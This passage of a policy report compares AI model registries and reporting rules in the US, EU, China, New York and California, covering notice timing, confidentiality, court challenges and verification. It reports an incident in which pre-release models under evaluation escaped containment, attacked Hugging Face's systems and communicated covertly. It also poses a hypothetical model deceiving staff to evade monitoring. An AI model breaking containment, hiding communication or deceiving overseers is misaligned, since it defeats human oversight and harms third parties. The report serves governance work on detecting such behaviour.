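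The effect of losing the registry would depend on how New York lost it. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal registry with almost the same contents, held by federal officials instead of DIGIT, but New York could no longer add model names and compute figures by rule. If the task force won in court with no federal law in place, nothing would replace the registry. A court might also strike down only section 1428, because the RAISE Act provides that the rest survives if one part is invalid. New York would then, like California, have incident reports and risk summaries but no register of the companies that must file them.

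## How early each registry would show a new model

The deadlines in the rules described so far are precise enough to compare on one calendar. A hypothetical American company, already on New York's register, trains a new general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It settles the training plan on January 11, 2027, starts the run on March 1 and finishes on July 12, when its engineers start using the model. The company releases it to the public on October 12 in New York, the EU and, unusually for an American model, mainland China.

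Commerce never finalised its 2024 rule, and no government has adopted the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed, so the dates for those two are when the company would have to act if they were in force.

| Design | First notice of the model | Time before release | What the authority learns that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 | January 15 | Nine months | The company plans a run above 10^26 operations |
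| EU notification | January 25 | Eight and a half months | The compute estimate and how the company made it |
| China's service filing | About August 12 | Two months | The company's self-assessment, and the model's answers through a test account |
| New York's registry and quarterly summaries | September 30 | 12 days | Catastrophic risks the company has assessed from internal use, perhaps without the model's name |
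| McKernon and colleagues | October 11 | One day | Eleven kinds of information, including size, compute and test results |

Only the US and EU notices arrive before the engineers start using the model. The Chinese filing arrives a month after they start, New York's summary eleven weeks after, and the filing under the McKernon design three months after. The two early notices also contain the least information about what the model can do, because there is no model to test in January.

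### What moves the dates

The proposed rule in the Federal Register would have required companies to report each quarter any large runs they planned for the next six months. The January 11 plan would meet the January 15 deadline. If the company settled the plan on January 18 instead, the next deadline would be April 15, more than six weeks into training. If it had settled the plan early the previous autumn, it would have notified officials on October 15, 2026, because training starts on March 1, within six months of that date. The date of the notice can therefore shift by half a year depending on when the company decided, which outsiders would find hard to establish.

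Officials would get test results long after the first email. The company would notify them again on July 15. If they sent their questions a week later, the company would have to answer by August 21. That is seven weeks before release, but nearly six weeks after its engineers got the model. If the company had not finished testing by then, officials might not get the results until the October round, which starts three days after release.

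The EU date is the least certain in the table. The company has two weeks to give notice from when it knows the model will cross the threshold. If it treated its compute estimate as provisional until the run started, it might not give notice until March 15. If it decided on a European launch only on September 1, it could wait until September 15. If a court interpreted the exclusion for pre-release research broadly, the duty might begin only on October 12, with notice due on October 26. The earliest and latest possible dates are nine months apart.

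The Chinese date is two months before launch, based on Beijing's average filing time. A company that expected officials to ask for changes would submit earlier. The separate algorithm filing is due within ten working days after launch, which here means by October 26. McKernon and colleagues described only the algorithm filing, so a reader relying on their survey would think that Chinese officials see new models later than they do. If the company did not offer the model in mainland China, Chinese officials would receive nothing.

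New York's date assumes that the summaries are due at the end of each calendar quarter. Under a different agreed schedule, the relevant summary could be due earlier, in mid-July, or after the release. The date also assumes that the company has assessed the risk of using the model internally and that the law applies to the model, which is doubtful if nobody develops or uses it in New York before release.

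The law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A company that followed such a framework would have the assessment on July 12, but the state's office would not hear about it for another 80 days. The office could try to close this gap with a rule requiring a summary within three days of the company's decision. The first notice would then arrive about July 15, and the company would only be summarising work it had already done.

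The registry itself would not show the new model, because the company is already listed. But a company with enough revenue needs a statement on file as soon as it starts training its first frontier model in New York, so a new name on the list in March would be a fair sign that a company had begun its first frontier training run, seven months before release.

McKernon and colleagues set no minimum period between registration and release, so officials could receive the most complete file in the table one day before release.

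Some of these dates would change if the company gave 20 selected customers access on September 1. In New York that counts as deployment, so the company would have to publish its transparency report that day instead of in October, unless the access was mainly for evaluating the model. Under the McKernon design, the company must register before it gives "members of the public" access, and it could argue that 20 selected customers are not the public.

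### The July 2026 incident as a test of notice

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said on July 21 that its pre-release models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office, but they do not say when, so it may have done so after the blog post.

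The breach involved two models. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, after the incident began but before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. The other, which Bastians and Herbosch describe as the main driver, was an internal model that OpenAI said was "not intended for public release". The table shows what prior notice each registry design would have required if it had been in force.

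| Design | The internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 | Notice of the planned run, if above 10^26 operations | The same |
| EU notification | Probably none | Notice before training, on the Commission's reading |
| China's service filing | None | None, unless OpenAI offered it to the public in mainland China |
| New York's registry and quarterly summaries | Perhaps a risk summary, if above 10^26 operations | Perhaps a risk summary, on the same condition |
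| McKernon and colleagues | None | A full filing by July 9 |

Only the 2024 US rule would have required OpenAI to give notice of the internal model before training it, whatever its intended use, and only if the model exceeded the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that public data do not confirm whether it did. LawAI wants California to require incident reports on all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. A registry could also cover all of these models, which would include an efficient internal model that falls below a compute threshold.

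California could have learned of the model beforehand. Its law was already in force, and on a quarterly schedule two summaries of internal-use risk would have been due by the end of June. But LawAI points out that the summaries include only the assessments a developer chooses to make. Because the summaries are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the state received a useful warning about the internal model or no mention of it.

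### Whether notice would have helped

If officials had known in the spring that OpenAI was training both models, they would probably have had two compute figures and a contact. In July, the containment of a test failed. The 2024 US rule listed questions about how a company protected its training and weights from attackers, which is a different problem from containing a model. Officials could have asked about containment under the rule's general heading of safety and reliability, though few would have thought to before July.

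New York's quarterly summaries would have offered the best chance of notice before the July incident. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight mechanisms. A thorough assessment of that risk might have described how the company isolated its tests, and an alert official could have asked whether the isolation was strong enough. Notice would have depended on both the company and the official examining this issue.

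Notice might have been more useful once the attack was known. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI identified its own models as involved five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). An office with a list of models under test and a contact for each could have called every frontier developer on the day of the disclosure. That would have saved time only if OpenAI already knew, or could quickly find out, that its models were involved.

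European officials also had less power to follow up in July than they have now. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. With a January notification, the AI Office would now know which model to examine in the summer. It is still unclear how far the Act applies to models that never leave the company. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duty to report serious incidents starts only once a model is on the market. Bastians and Herbosch mention a broader view, that the Act's duties apply throughout the development of any model meant for Europe, although regulators cannot enforce them until its release. That would help with GPT-5.6 Sol but not with a model that its developer never means to sell.

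MLex (2026) reported in September that this incident and a similar one involving Anthropic had led lawmakers and legal experts to question the exclusion for research and testing. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that it does not apply to a model that escapes a closed test and affects real systems, whatever the developer intended. But the regulator could make that argument only after the escape, so it cannot provide prior notice of the model.

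### How long models stay inside and how fast new ones follow

Companies seldom publish the date on which a training run ended or their staff began using the model, so there is little evidence on holding times. The two models in the July incident show how much these times can vary. OpenAI confirmed the limited offering of GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 13 days later, on July 9. The full holding time was presumably longer, because the company had the model before it announced the offering. The internal model had no planned release, so its developer might never have to register it under a rule tied to release.

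Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. Companies may hold back models with dangerous abilities, and have reason to use their best systems to speed up their own research before releasing them. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, but the July incident fits it. Outsiders can also be slow to learn what happens in the meantime. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was investigating a May incident involving OpenAI agents, days after a report on the incident was published.

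The evidence on the pace of new versions is slightly better. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol eleven months later. If each 0.1 step in the number is one version, OpenAI produced six in that time, or about one every eight weeks. This is only a rough guide, because developers can skip numbers or use them for minor changes.

At that pace, most new versions will be upgrades, and an upgrade changes the order in which the authorities learn about a model. Suppose the company in the example spends August and early September training its new model further, using another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. It gives the improved version to its engineers on September 20 and releases it to the public on December 1.

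- **EU:** no new notification, because the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model.
- **China:** possibly nothing, if the service keeps its name.
- **McKernon and colleagues:** only a new name by November 30, because the model used just 10% more compute, unless a test of dangerous capabilities shows a large jump.
- **US proposed rule:** answers by about November 21. The October 15 notification would still cover the run that ended in July, and the questions that followed would extend to any other training.
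- **New York:** a summary on September 30, two months before release, if the company has assessed the new version by then.

New York moves from fourth to first because its summaries are due on fixed dates, regardless of the size of a training run. This result depends on when the engineers get the upgrade, though. If they got it on October 1, New York might not learn of it until December 31, a month after the public.

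### Whether notice before training says too little

McKernon and colleagues chose a late filing date partly because developers cannot report a model's capabilities before testing it. They are right about the content of an early filing, since officials cannot learn from a January notice whether the finished model will be good at breaking into computers.

But this doesn't mean officials should wait for the results. In the July incident, the harm happened during the evaluation meant to measure the models' abilities, so a filing with the finished results would have arrived too late. Only notice before the test could have helped, and it would have needed to describe the test and its containment as well as the models.

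Early notice also gives officials time to prepare. In the example, they have almost six months between the January notice and the first internal use in July. They could use that time to recruit testers, agree on access to the model and ask the company when it plans its first dangerous-capability tests. A government that first hears of the model in October has to do all this when the public already has the model. The January notice would be of very little use to an office that didn't follow it up.

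Later filings are hard to time. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on non-public models. They cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which argues that periodic reporting removes the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. But with quarterly reports, an average of about six and a half weeks would pass between a model entering internal use on a random day and the next report. If new versions really follow every eight weeks, the next version may be nearly ready by the time officials read about the current one.

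LawAI's proposals for California would reduce this delay. Developers would still report quarterly, and would have to disclose any model they had judged to be, or likely to become, dangerous enough to risk a catastrophe. They would also have to update the state within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeded the level they last reported. If the company in the example discovered on June 28, during training, that its model had become far better at attacking software, it would have to tell the state by June 29, whereas New York's current schedule would let it wait until September 30.

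## Who may see what is filed

The earliest filings contain some of the facts that companies most want to keep secret, such as the size of an unannounced training run. A company will presumably tell officials more about such a run if it trusts them not to share the information with competitors. But secrecy also keeps the filing from most of the people who could notice a mistake. If a developer published a figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model, Epoch AI could compare it with public information about the company's chips, and an employee who knew the true figure could object. A few officials would have to catch the error without that help if the figure went only to a government office.

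New York's law shows both sides of this trade-off. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, a developer may redact the safety documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act gives no right to redact the confidential reports to DIGIT, so officials could receive details that the public never sees. Nobody knows yet how much more companies will disclose in these reports, and a company can still write a vague summary.

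Secrecy also has a political drawback. Hadfield and colleagues argue that it is not democratically legitimate for AI companies alone to know what they are building. Their registry would keep trade secrets confidential and share other information with the public, but they do not specify what that information would be. If the registry shared very little, a few civil servants would learn what the companies are building, but voters would be no better informed.

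### What each kind of information could give away

A developer's name and address are harmless and usually public already. The names of its contact persons are more sensitive, because an attacker who knew which three people must answer DIGIT's inquiries could send them a fake one.

Compute and data figures are more sensitive before a model's release than after it. Competitors who saw a January notice of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run could infer that a large model might arrive in the autumn. After release, the figure is worth much less to them, and outsiders can often estimate it roughly anyway. An office could therefore keep the figure secret until release and then publish it, though none of the regimes described so far requires this.

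Details of a model's architecture stay valuable for longer, because a competitor could use them in its next model. Few members of the public could use them, so there is a good case for keeping them confidential.

Dangerous capabilities are the hardest case for disclosure. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen, but publishing the prompts that produced the help would make it easier for such a person to do so. An authority can publish the finding and withhold the method. Before the model is released, publishing even the finding might be too risky, since thieves could learn from it which company's weights are worth stealing.

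The public has little use for the details of security measures, which would greatly help a thief. New York still requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights, and relies on redaction to remove the dangerous parts.

All this information becomes more sensitive when one office holds it for every company. A spy who copied a full registry could look for the most capable model with the weakest protection, which no single company's files would reveal.

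### The written rules compared

| Regime | What the public can see | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Unspecified information that is not a trade secret | Size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, as far as they are trade secrets |
| US order of 2023, since revoked | None of the companies' answers | Training plans, holders of the weights, security measures, red-team results |
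| EU model notifications | A list of models with systemic risk | The compute estimate and any arguments against classification |
| China's filings | Short entries and filing numbers | Data sources, self-assessments, test questions and a test account |
| New York's RAISE Act | A list of registered developers, and their published safety documents | Contact persons, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |

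The US order had the strictest secrecy rules. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing information a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it is against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. New York's act has no comparable penalty for leaks, though other state laws may apply. The federal rule protected companies well, but it is one reason outsiders cannot judge whether the 2024 survey of developers was useful.

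In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have made developers register details of foundation models in a public database. The EU ended up much closer to their plan, since the Commission only has to publish a list of models. Article 52, as shown on the European Commission's page, has an exception for trade secrets, but it could hardly justify leaving a model off the list when it is already sold under its own name.

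China's officials hold the most, while the country's long public list gives outsiders little to check.

### New York's exemptions and the ownership lists

New York's public-records law gives anyone access to a state agency's records unless an exemption applies. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports, including any that DIGIT passes to another authority. DIGIT's annual reports, which start in 2028, must include anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If ten companies are on the public list and only two sell a model that controls other software, readers of a report about such a model could narrow the developer down to those two. DIGIT may have to describe incidents so generally that readers learn little from them.

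The exemption for the quarterly summaries appears to cite the wrong section. The bill exempts reports of internal-use risk made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the exemption would otherwise cover nothing and section 1422 calls for a confidential way to submit the summaries. If a court refused, DIGIT could use the records law's general exemption for trade secrets and for information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position. That exemption would protect a training method better than an embarrassing safety finding.

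Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists required information on ownership structure as one difference between New York's law and California's. The bill neither requires DIGIT to publish the owners nor includes the ownership lists among the exempt records.

The ordinary rule should therefore apply. A journalist could request a company's disclosure statement, and DIGIT would have to release the owners' names unless a general exemption covered them. A private company could argue that the list would help competitors, and an individual investor could cite privacy. Those arguments would be weak if the company had already announced the investor. The public also has good reason to want the list, which could show that a foreign government's fund holds a stake. DIGIT could prevent years of disputes by settling the question in a rule before most companies file.

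### Protecting the registry itself

Hadfield and colleagues wanted their registry to be "highly secure" against hackers. New York's bill is slightly more specific, requiring DIGIT to take all reasonable precautions to restrict reports on internal use to authorised staff and protect them from unauthorised access. The bill sets no technical standard, and this clause does not expressly cover incident reports about models in public use. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September, so it will find it hard to build a storage system that can resist a foreign intelligence service.

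The surest protection is to hold less information, as the 2024 design does by leaving out the locations of data centres. An office could go further and read security documents on the company's premises, recording only the date of the visit and its conclusions. But in an emergency, officials would then have to ask the company for the details, perhaps while its staff were dealing with a break-in.

### Trade secrets

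A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company normally keeps its trade secret when it files the information confidentially, but loses it if the government publishes the filing. In the United States, the company can then argue that the government has taken its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

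The Supreme Court considered such a claim in a 1984 case about pesticide registration. It held that Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it filed while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it filed after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. AI registries face the same issue. If New York promises secrecy now and decides in 2029 to publish old summaries, companies will have a much stronger claim than if the law had allowed later publication from the start.

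Recent claims have failed on narrower grounds. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report on their prices to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the property claim against the law as a whole. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

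The AI company xAI made a similar claim against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest on its face. The trial judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not identified its own secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. A company with a more specific complaint might do better.

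### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and companies can invoke it against disclosure laws. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result often depends on which of three tests a court chooses.

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, and most laws pass it.

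| Required disclosure | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from shops about phone radiation (2019) | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Social media companies' reports on content moderation (2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Online services' reports on risks to children (2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Drug makers' price reports to Oregon (2025) | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Published summaries of AI training data (March 2026) | Intermediate | Still in force, on appeal |
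| A company's own emissions, including those from the energy it buys (November 2026) | Intermediate | Still in force, case continues |
| Suppliers' and customers' emissions, and climate-related financial risks (November 2026) | Strict | Blocked while the case continues |

All these rulings come from the Ninth Circuit or a trial court beneath it. They matter directly for California's law, but courts in New York do not have to follow them.

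In the AI case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, Judge Jesus Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and was not convinced that the summaries would be useless to all customers. He refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the state demanded more than it needed. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, and the court had published no ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their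 training data?* (2026).

A registry that keeps its filings secret should be easier to defend than a law that forces companies to publish. The Oregon ruling supports this, since the court upheld a reporting requirement even though the state mostly publishes the reports. According to PhRMA's (2026) petition for Supreme Court review, the ruling applied intermediate scrutiny to all "government reporting requirements". Secrecy is not a complete defence, though. Under the blocked California law on risks to children, companies would have had to give their reports to the attorney general on request, and those reports were exempt from public disclosure. The court still objected that companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful.

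The content of a filing may therefore matter more than who sees it. The November ruling on California's climate laws is the clearest example. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished reports of past emissions from climate-risk assessments, which require predictions about an uncertain future and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

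Most registry fields, such as a developer's name, its owners and the compute it has used, are facts about the company itself, like its emissions figures. Summaries of catastrophic risk look more like the blocked climate assessments, because they also concern harms that may never happen. New York and California can reply that each developer writes its own safety framework and summarises assessments of its own product, so the state does not dictate how it must think about the risk. This makes the summaries easier to defend than the climate assessments, but a company that wanted to challenge them now has a recent precedent to cite.

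Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and not to make them adopt the government's view of disputed questions. A registry could follow this advice by asking which tests a company ran, on which version of a model, and with what scores. Officials could compare such answers more easily than general statements about risk. But they would lose the company's interpretation of the scores, which matters because its engineers know the model best.

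### Sharing reports with other states

A secret filing helps only the authority that receives it, unless that authority can pass it on. In September 2026 Narayan proposed that New York send frontier AI safety reports to other states securely through financial regulators' existing platform. He starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found an unintended way to communicate. Officials in another state would want to know this quickly, so they could ask other developers whether their tests had the same weakness.

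The proposal suits New York because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator. State financial regulators already share records through systems such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which handles licences for mortgage lenders and other firms. The New York State Senate's text also authorises DIGIT to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, considering matters such as the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need for coordination. It may also take trade secrets and national security into account.

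Suppose a developer determines on February 1, 2027 that one of its models deceived its staff to evade monitoring, in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer must report the incident to New York by February 4 and to California by February 16. If DIGIT reviewed the report and posted it on the platform on February 5, authorised officials in California could read it 11 days before the developer's deadline for reporting to them. A state with no frontier AI law could also receive a warning it would otherwise never get.

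According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California and Illinois, like New York, accept compliance with certain equivalent federal standards. This does not transfer reports between states, so it cannot replace a shared channel.

The main legal weakness is that New York's bill exempts a transmitted report from New York's public-records law but cannot exempt it from another state's. A newspaper in a state without a suitable exemption could request that state's copy. Narayan is right that New York needs no new legislation to send a report, but some recipient states might need new legislation to keep it secret. Until they pass it, DIGIT could limit full reports to states whose law clearly protects them.

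Each recipient also adds people who could leak a report or lose a password. If five officials in each of 20 other states had access, 100 more people could read what DIGIT had restricted to its own small staff. A platform built for licensing records may not be secure enough for a description of how a model escaped. It may also not include the office that handles incident reports, since California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator.

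Developers might write less if their reports can be shared with other states. New York's act does not restrict what another state may do with a shared report, so a company would have to assume that several attorneys general might read its summary and look for grounds to sue. A written agreement could require recipients to use the report only for safety purposes and forbid them to pass it on, though some states may be unwilling to ignore evidence that a company broke their law.

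DIGIT could avoid some of these problems by sending a short alert first, with the date, the kind of failure and a contact at DIGIT, but no company name or technical details. An official who needed more could then request the full report. For an incident like the one in July, a two-line warning that isolated agents had found a way to communicate would have been enough for other states to start calling developers.

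## Whether filings are complete, true and used

Most of the informative filings are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell when one is missing or wrong. The office that runs a registry needs its own ways to find developers that have not filed, check the figures others have filed, and act on what it learns.

### Finding developers that have not filed

A developer can hide a training run from officials more easily than from the companies that supply its chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could require reports from cloud companies as well as developers, keep an international register of AI chips, and use public information to estimate how much computing power each company has. They warn that these measures could leak commercial secrets and threaten personal privacy.

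Reports from cloud companies are the strongest check on a developer that rents its chips. Suppose a developer reports training compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below New York's threshold, and its cloud company reports that it used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed the chips could have performed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^26 operations

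At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total is 2.1 × 10^26, more than 2.5 times what the developer reported. The developer may still have reported truthfully, since it may have used many of the chips for failed experiments or to answer customers' queries. But an official would know which developer to contact and how large a gap it has to explain.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers. Cloud reports also provide no independent check on a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be reporting on itself. A chip register would still help in that case, because chip sellers would report how many chips the developer had bought. Officials could then work out the most training it could do, though they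 would not know how it divided the chips between training models and serving customers.

Public estimates are a weaker check. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if it estimates 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.8 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^25. The method can expose a gross understatement, but not a developer that reported a run of 1.1 × 10^26 as 9 × 10^25. It does not work for internal models, because they have no public test scores.

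Employees know about internal models. Zhang Ying (2026), in an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu about the Hugging Face break-in, cites security experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication during tests in May but let training continue. If that is right, some staff saw a warning sign two months before the attack. Reporting it to a regulator could have given officials more useful notice than any compute figure.

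The EU now has a confidential channel for such reports, which Gao describes as open to people who work with AI providers. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain if its developer gives them inadequate documentation, and anyone can report a suspected violation. The people who know most may find the whistleblower channel hardest to use, because EU law can do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco whose employer fires them.

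California's SB 53 protects only some employees in San Francisco. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The main protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster would be well placed to notice an unreported training run, but may fall outside that group.

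### The AI Office's requests for information

Officials can also ask developers directly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The August 24 date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

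Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the requests. According to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), more than 30 providers received them. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

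The requests could help the office find missing notifications. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which implies that other providers received requests too. If the office asked those other providers how much compute they had used, a company that had failed to notify would have to admit it or risk a fine for a false answer. The full questions are not public, so it is unclear whether the office asked this.

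The blog also reports that the copyright requests went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summaries of their training data. In those cases the office seems to have noticed that a document was missing and sent a formal letter, which is how officials should use a registry. But the office can only write to companies it already knows about, so it still needs cloud reports, complaints or whistleblowers to find the rest.

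### What officials can verify from records

Officials can check most facts in a filing against other records, but claims about a model's capabilities or dangers are much harder to verify.

| Claim in a filing | Record that can test it | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company's name, address and owners | Corporate and securities filings | Owners behind shell companies |
| Training compute | Chip logs and cloud bills | How much of the work went into this model |
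| Training data | Stored files and training logs | Whether the developer used other files too |
| Test results | Transcripts of the tests | Whether better testing would have found more |
| Security measures | An inspection | Whether a skilled attacker could still get in |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | The company's written assessment | Whether its judgement is sound, and what it did not assess |

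*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, lists verification among the field's unsolved research questions. Outsiders need ways to confirm a developer's claims about its data, computing and models, ideally without seeing trade secrets. A registry can require accurate answers long before anyone can reliably check them all.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one possible method for checking a developer's report of a training run. AI chips would occasionally record a short code, called a fingerprint, that changes if any of the weights they are processing changes. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its code, its data and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run to check that they got the same weights. They would also check that the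 saved copies matched the chips' fingerprints.

Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of full speed. That would be expensive for a state office, though it would cost far less than the original run. Officials could use a similar fingerprint to confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested. None of the registries described so far requires these records.

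Company logs are a simpler option. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing. Each entry would show the chip-hours a job used and details such as the chip type, user, model and data. Auditors could add up the entries and compare the total with the number of chips the company owns or rents, so a company hiding a training run would have to log it as something else.

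Dean and Larsen designed this system to verify that companies had slowed their research on new capabilities. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough for that, because companies would face strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Even that error could hide a frontier run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If the error were 6% of total computing power, a company of that size could use about 102,000 H100s without the auditors noticing. At 40% of full speed, these would perform 10^26 operations in about 28 days. The audit would still be very useful for tracking how companies divide their computing power, but a clean result would not prove that there was no unreported run.

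### The Carnegie report and California's missing audits

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, 2026, examines California's approach to checking filings. It starts from the dilemma that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

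Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and recommend strengthening it. They want California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say three early choices will shape the system for years: which companies it covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

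Accuracy depends most on how much detail the law requires. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore comply by truthfully stating that it did not test for biological risks. Officials can penalise a false statement but have little basis for rejecting a true one that contains almost no information.

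California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors who could check these statements. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on independent verification organisations and the other on a state registry of AI auditors. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The state must set the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, and the auditor registry starts in 2029.

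On November 18 the state published recommendations that would change this. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hadfield, who proposed a national registry in 2023, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Compulsory checks during training would improve the accuracy of filings far more than another field on a form, but legislators have not yet adopted them.

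### Who reads the filings

In California, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the centre described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the office to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. The review duty does not mention the summaries, although they are more likely than incident reports to contain an early warning.

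The Office of Emergency Services has had its own AI science adviser, Michael Chen, since June 2026. Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, announced his placement and that of a second adviser, Justin Norman, at the Department of Technology. Chen previously worked at METR, where he advised developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks and helped review one company's report on sabotage by AI agents. His work for the state includes safety incidents and risks from internal use, so he is well suited to work on the filings.

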